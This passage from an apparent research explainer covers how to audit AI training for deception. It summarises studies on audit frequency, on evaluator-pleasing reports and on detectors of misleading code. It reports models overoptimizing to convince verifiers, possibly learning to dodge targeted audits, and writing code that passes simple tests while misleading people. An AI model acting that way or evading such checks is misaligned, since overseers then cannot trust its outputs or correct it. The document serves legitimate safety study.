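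Kirchner and colleagues tested repeated retraining in a version of their game without roles, where the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. They trained each prover until fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct, then used its correct and incorrect solutions to train the next verifier. Provers generally took longer to overoptimize in later rounds. Verifiers became more resistant to other kinds of attack only in some cases. The contractors' accuracy did not change significantly, but this result also comes from the flawed pilot.

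A developer therefore needs both kinds of data. The developer can retrain on most of the failures while keeping a reserve untouched until the seller is final. If the seller fails on the reserve and the developer repairs the seller, the next check needs a new reserve.

A new reserve should contain new houses and questions about other facts, as well as new people, because a seller that has passed repeated tests about the garage and the basement may have become honest only about garages and basements. Nobody who is developing the seller should see these houses or questions.

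### How often to audit during training

Checks during training can also change what the planner learns. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, studied this with language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They trained a model against an ordinary reward model and audited some of its outputs. Two stronger reward models scored the audited outputs instead, and an output received a penalty if the ordinary reward model had overrated it by more than a set tolerance.

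The researchers varied the chance of an audit and the size of the fine but kept their product the same. They judged the results by having separate language models compare the trained model's replies with those from before training.

| Audits | Chance of an audit | Fine | Trained reply preferred | Share of the reward gain that the stronger models didn't support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
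| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |

Frequent mild audits produced better replies than rare severe ones. However, most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2 and 5 per cent, and each row is based on only three training runs. Wang and colleagues partly attribute the difference to noise, since a rare, very large fine lets a few outputs dominate an update. The result may therefore depend more on the training algorithm than on how deterrence works in general.

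Rare audits look better in the last column, where they halved the unsupported share of the gain. That share resembles the falsehoods a predictor overlooks, so for a deception check it may matter more than the overall quality of the replies. The stronger reward models had supplied the audit scores and were no longer neutral, so the researchers used separate judges. A developer who uses people's beliefs in training likewise needs different people for the final test.

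The targeted audits examined outputs that the ordinary reward model scored much higher than a second reward model did. Per audit, they improved the replies about as much as random audits. They were meant to cover 5 per cent of outputs, but the two reward models disagreed more as training went on, and the share rose to 8.2 per cent. There was also weak evidence that the planner may have learned to evade the targeted audits. Outputs just below the threshold for an audit were 3.7 per cent more common than expected, compared with 0.1 per cent under random audits. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points. It seems prudent to choose at least some audits at random, so that a planner can't learn to avoid them all.

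The experiment gives a reason to spread checks out during training, but no people took part in its audits, so the right frequency for checks on human beliefs could be quite different.

### When the testers do not know the truth

So far we have assumed that the developer knows s, but sometimes nobody knows, for example, whether the wiring behind a wall is safe. The testers then have only their best guess, ŝ. If the developer trains the seller to keep F(b, ŝ) low, the seller does best by giving buyers the same beliefs as the testers, so it learns to pass on the testers' mistakes.

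*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses the similar problem of training an AI system to report what it believes about things its evaluators can't observe. In one example, the system judges whether code is correct. An engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss subtler errors in harder code. In training, a system that reports whether the code is correct therefore behaves identically to one that reports what the engineer would say. They differ only on the harder code, where the engineer can't tell which answer is right.

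The paper proves two results about idealized agents that find the best policy under any change in their environment:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them, every such agent ends up reporting what the evaluator would say.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour one such agent over another may still produce one that reports what the evaluator would say.

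The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment come close to the first case. Two simple tests gave wrong results in predictable ways, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests.

The second result affects what a held-out check can show. A seller that passes every test about garages, leaks and boundaries may never create false beliefs, or it may create only those its testers can't detect. A rate of false beliefs below 1 per cent on facts the developer can verify therefore doesn't limit the rate on facts nobody can verify.

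The theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system agree on which variables exist. Their results concern training that depends on behaviour alone, so they do not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

A fact that is hidden now may also become known later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from the orbit of Uranus before anyone had observed it through a telescope. A developer could record what buyers believe about the wiring and compare those beliefs with the truth when an electrician opens the wall a year later. That wait may be too long if the planner is already in use.

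The developer could also plant the facts by hiding a fault in a test house, telling the seller about it, and running the check with testers who don't know. But planted cases may be easier to detect than natural ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It was almost perfect at recognizing bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on wrong programs from Wen's team's own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.
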